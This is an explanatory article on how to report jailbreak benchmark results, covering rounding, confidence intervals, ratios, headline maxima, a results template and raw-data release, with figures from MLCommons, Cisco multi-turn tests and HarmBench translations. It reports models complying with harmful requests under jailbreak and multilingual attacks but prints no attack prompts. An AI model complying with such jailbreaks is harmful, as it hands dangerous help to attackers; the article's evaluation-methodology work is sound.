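*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates of unsafe responses for 11 kinds of harm to two decimal places, without counts. For unmodified prompts about violent crime, the rate is 1.56%. Eight systems each received 24 prompts of each kind, so 1.56% corresponds to three unsafe responses out of 192. The other ten rates for unmodified prompts also match whole numbers out of 192, and the 11 counts add up to 234 out of 2,112, which rounds to the published overall rate of 11.08%.

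The decimals let a reader reconstruct the missing counts, but they suggest far more precision than the test has. One more unsafe response would have raised the rate for violent crime by half a percentage point. Even if the 192 responses were independent, the interval would run from 0.5% to 4.5%.

Mistakes by the judge may matter more. In a validation sample, the benchmark's judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. If it had done so throughout the test, the overall rate should be at least 37.9%, but the published rates are 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one. The validation error rate therefore can't hold for the whole test, and readers can't work out the right one from the published figures. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise estimates. Reporting whole percentages would have shown this imprecision in the table itself.

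Grades can also hide a small sample. The benchmark grades a system "Excellent" only if its failure rate is 0.1% or less. Each system received 264 unmodified prompts, so one failure is a rate of 0.4% and only a perfect score qualifies. But a perfect score on 264 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%, 14 times the threshold.

A simple rule is to report a success rate no more finely than one more success would change it. One decimal place in a percentage therefore requires about 1,000 trials, since one success in 1,000 is 0.1%. Neuwinger and colleagues report success rates for Qwen3.5-27B of 0.5% on the original English HarmBench prompts and 0.4% on translations into dozens of languages. The 0.5% is one success in 200 prompts, so it is less precise than the 0.4%, even though both have one decimal place.

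Headlines and summaries often pick the highest rate. An "up to" figure should therefore come with the number of systems tested, the median and the name of the system that produced the maximum. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that success rates in Cisco's tests of 15 models climbed "as high as 88%". That rate is for one model in one configuration, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on lowered it by more than 40 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude models had rates of 11% to 16%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, about 8%. The article does add that the maximum is an order of magnitude above the lowest result, but someone who reads only the headline may think that all the models collapsed.

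A ratio doesn't show the underlying rates. System A is five times as likely to comply with a harmful request in Swahili as in English, but that would also be true if the rates were 0.05% and 0.01% instead of 35% and 7%. The ratio is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 10.

Anyone who reports a ratio should give both rates next to it, with their counts, because low starting rates produce large ratios. In the Cisco tests, GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold when attackers could use several turns, an increase of 22 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose only fourfold, but that was an increase of 55 points. In the MLCommons results, jailbreaks made unsafe responses about violent crime almost 11 times as common, the largest ratio among the 11 kinds of harm, but the rate under attack was 16.67%, the third lowest. The starting rate for violent crime came from just three unsafe responses.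 The ratio would have been 32 if there had been one, and five if there had been six.

Thresholds for action need the same care. Cisco's researchers propose holding back a new version of a model if it gets worse by three percentage points on any of the most effective attack procedures or content types. If such a subgroup has 100 prompts, the true attack success rate is 20% for both versions, and the results are independent, the new version will look at least three points worse about one time in three. The researchers also call for "slice-support" labels, which would show how much data each subgroup has and expose this problem.

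### How readers misjudge uncertainty

Readers can misunderstand the error bars on a chart. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to adjust an online chart of two means with error bars until the difference was just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance. They didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard-error bars, which are about half as long, or recognise that it matters whether the two means are independent.

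These mistakes matter for charts of jailbreak results, which often compare systems that received the same requests. Such charts should therefore include a label explaining what the error bars represent, and should show the difference between the systems separately, with its own interval.

Readers can also recognize that an interval shows uncertainty but misunderstand what is uncertain. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, compared 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely a study measured an average, with 95% prediction intervals, which show how widely individual results vary. Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw prediction intervals.

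In a second experiment, rescaling the axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animations that show one possible outcome after another worked better. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) found in three preregistered randomised experiments that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

A reader with this confusion would take an attack success rate of "20%, with an interval of 11% to 29%" to mean that any given request has between an 11% and a 29% chance of succeeding. In the earlier example with that result, 32 of the 50 requests never succeeded in ten attempts, five always did, and only five succeeded exactly twice. Testers who have made several attempts at each request can prevent the misunderstanding with a small histogram of each request's success rate.

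In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) ran an online experiment to test eight ways of displaying uncertainty. They warn that when a design emphasises the averages, readers may overlook the uncertainty and judge the size of an effect by the distance between the averages on the page. That is a reason to avoid thick bars with faint error lines.

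Readers can also misjudge rates in text if they pay more attention to the number of cases than to the total they come from, which psychologists call *denominator neglect*. "24 successful fraud attacks in English" may sound worse than "five in Swahili", though the rate in Swahili is about four times as high. Converting both to "8 in 100" and "33 in 100" makes the rates easier to compare but hides that there were only 15 Swahili requests. It is safest to give the original counts and the percentage together, as in "5 of 15 (33%)".

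### A template for the results

The table below reports the whole test of systems A and B. The "removed" column counts requests that reviewers took out before sending the rest. Missing or unintelligible responses are labeled "unclear" and stay in the denominator as failed attacks. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals. The percentages have no decimals because one request changes every cell's rate by at least a third of a percentage point.

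| Cell | Removed | Sent | A: successes | A: unclear | A: rate | B: successes | B: unclear | B: rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English fraud | 7 | 300 | 24 | 0 | 8% (5–12) | 39 | 2 | 13% (10–17) |
| English weapons | 3 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 4% (2–10) | 9 | 0 | 9% (5–16) |
| Hindi fraud | 3 | 60 | 12 | 1 | 20% (12–32) | 9 | 1 | 15% (8–26) |
| Hindi weapons | 1 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 15% (5–36) | 3 | 0 | 15% (5–36) |
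| Swahili fraud* | 3 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 33% (15–58) | 2 | 0 | 13% (4–38) |
| Swahili weapons* | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 40% (12–77) | 1 | 0 | 20% (4–62) |
| **All, pooled** | **18** | **500** | **50** | **6** | **10% (8–13)** | **63** | **3** | **13% (10–16)** |

\* Fewer than 20 requests.

The matching chart is a dot plot with one row per cell, in the same order as the table, and a horizontal axis from 0% to 80%. Each row has a filled dot for A and an open dot for B just below it. A thin line through each dot shows its interval, and the counts are in the right margin. The lines in the English rows are short and close to the left edge. A's line in the bottom row crosses most of the chart, so readers are unlikely to mistake the 40% for a precise figure. A cell without successes would have its dot at zero and a line reaching to the interval's upper limit.

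The fixed order keeps cells with few attempts from clustering at the top and bottom. A narrow second panel shows B's rate minus A's for each language. In English, B's rate is 5 percentage points higher, with a paired interval of 2 to 8 points.

In the text, the main finding for system A might read:

> System A complied with 7 of 20 harmful requests in Swahili (35%, 95% interval 18% to 57%) and 28 of 400 in English (7%, 5% to 10%). Each request had one attempt, and four unintelligible Swahili responses count as failed attacks.

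A headline could be "System A complied with 50 of 500 harmful requests, most often in Swahili (7 of 20)". "Up to 40% of attacks succeed" would also be accurate, but it would base the main result on two successes in five attempts.

Readers also need some information that doesn't fit in the table:

- what counted as a trial and a success, how many attempts each request got, and when testing stopped
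- where the requests came from, and how many distinct requests, templates and human testers there were
- the exact version and settings of each system, the dates of the test, and whether filters were on
- the rules for exclusions, and whether the testers set them before seeing results
- the judge's version and instructions, with its correct and incorrect verdicts on human-labelled responses for each system and language
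- the interval method and the clusters it accounts for
- the weights behind every combined rate
- all comparisons the testers made, including those they don't report
- which material they are withholding, and who may inspect it

Testers can report exclusions the way *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does. The researchers gave a political questionnaire to five models in three languages, and completed 3,712 of 3,720 planned calls. The eight missing calls were all to Mistral Large, which kept returning errors. One French answer was not a number, which left 3,711 usable responses. A supplement lists the losses by model and language, so readers can check whether they affect a comparison. Each record also includes the exact model version, the time and the settings.

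### Releasing the raw results

Readers who want to use other weights, treat unclear responses differently or make a paired comparison need the result of each attempt, which a summary table doesn't give. But full jailbreak transcripts may contain working attacks and dangerous answers. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts, templates and code, and share the detailed evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Neuwinger and colleagues released their harmful prompts and jailbreak wrappers behind a content warning. They argue that the prompts shown in their paper offer no practical help to an attacker.

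As a compromise, testers can often publish a file with one row per attempt and no prompts or responses. Each row needs a code for the request, the request's category and language, codes for the template and the tester, the system, the attempt number, and the verdicts of the judge and any human readers. Readers can then recompute nearly every rate and interval. The codes should not reveal which published attack a template belongs to if attackers could use that to learn what works best on a particular system. If even the coded results are too sensitive to publish, counts for each cell are still better than percentages.

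### What official guidance covers

The closest official guidance is a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses how to quantify uncertainty, including variation between repeated responses and between possible test questions. It advises evaluators to consider reporting results for single items as well as totals, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and has a section on qualifying claims. The draft focuses on what models can do, but notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

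The template follows this advice and is more specific about exclusions, small cells and the judge's mistakes. It is more restrictive about transcripts because of their content.

The template's yes-or-no success rate doesn't show how severe the failures are. The Princeton researchers recommend also reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, since a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent but harmless ones. Testers whose judge grades severity can add a column for serious successes, with the same denominator. The researchers also ask for the variation between repeated runs of each task, which readers could calculate from the file of individual attempts.

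A second NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It recommends that evaluators state whether a result applies to a fixed set of questions or to similar questions in general, and that they disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. For the table above, this means stating that the intervals apply to similar requests in general and were calculated by treating the requests as independent.

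NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an international best-practice document, puts red-team testing and the interpretation of results outside its scope. It comes from a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document does recommend checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and using a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items. It was published in July 2026 but still cites the January draft of AI 800-2.

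Help Net Security notes that NIST's risk management framework and Article 15 of the EU AI Act call for testing against attacks, but that neither specifies whether the attacks should be single-turn or multi-turn, or requires labels showing how much data each subgroup has.
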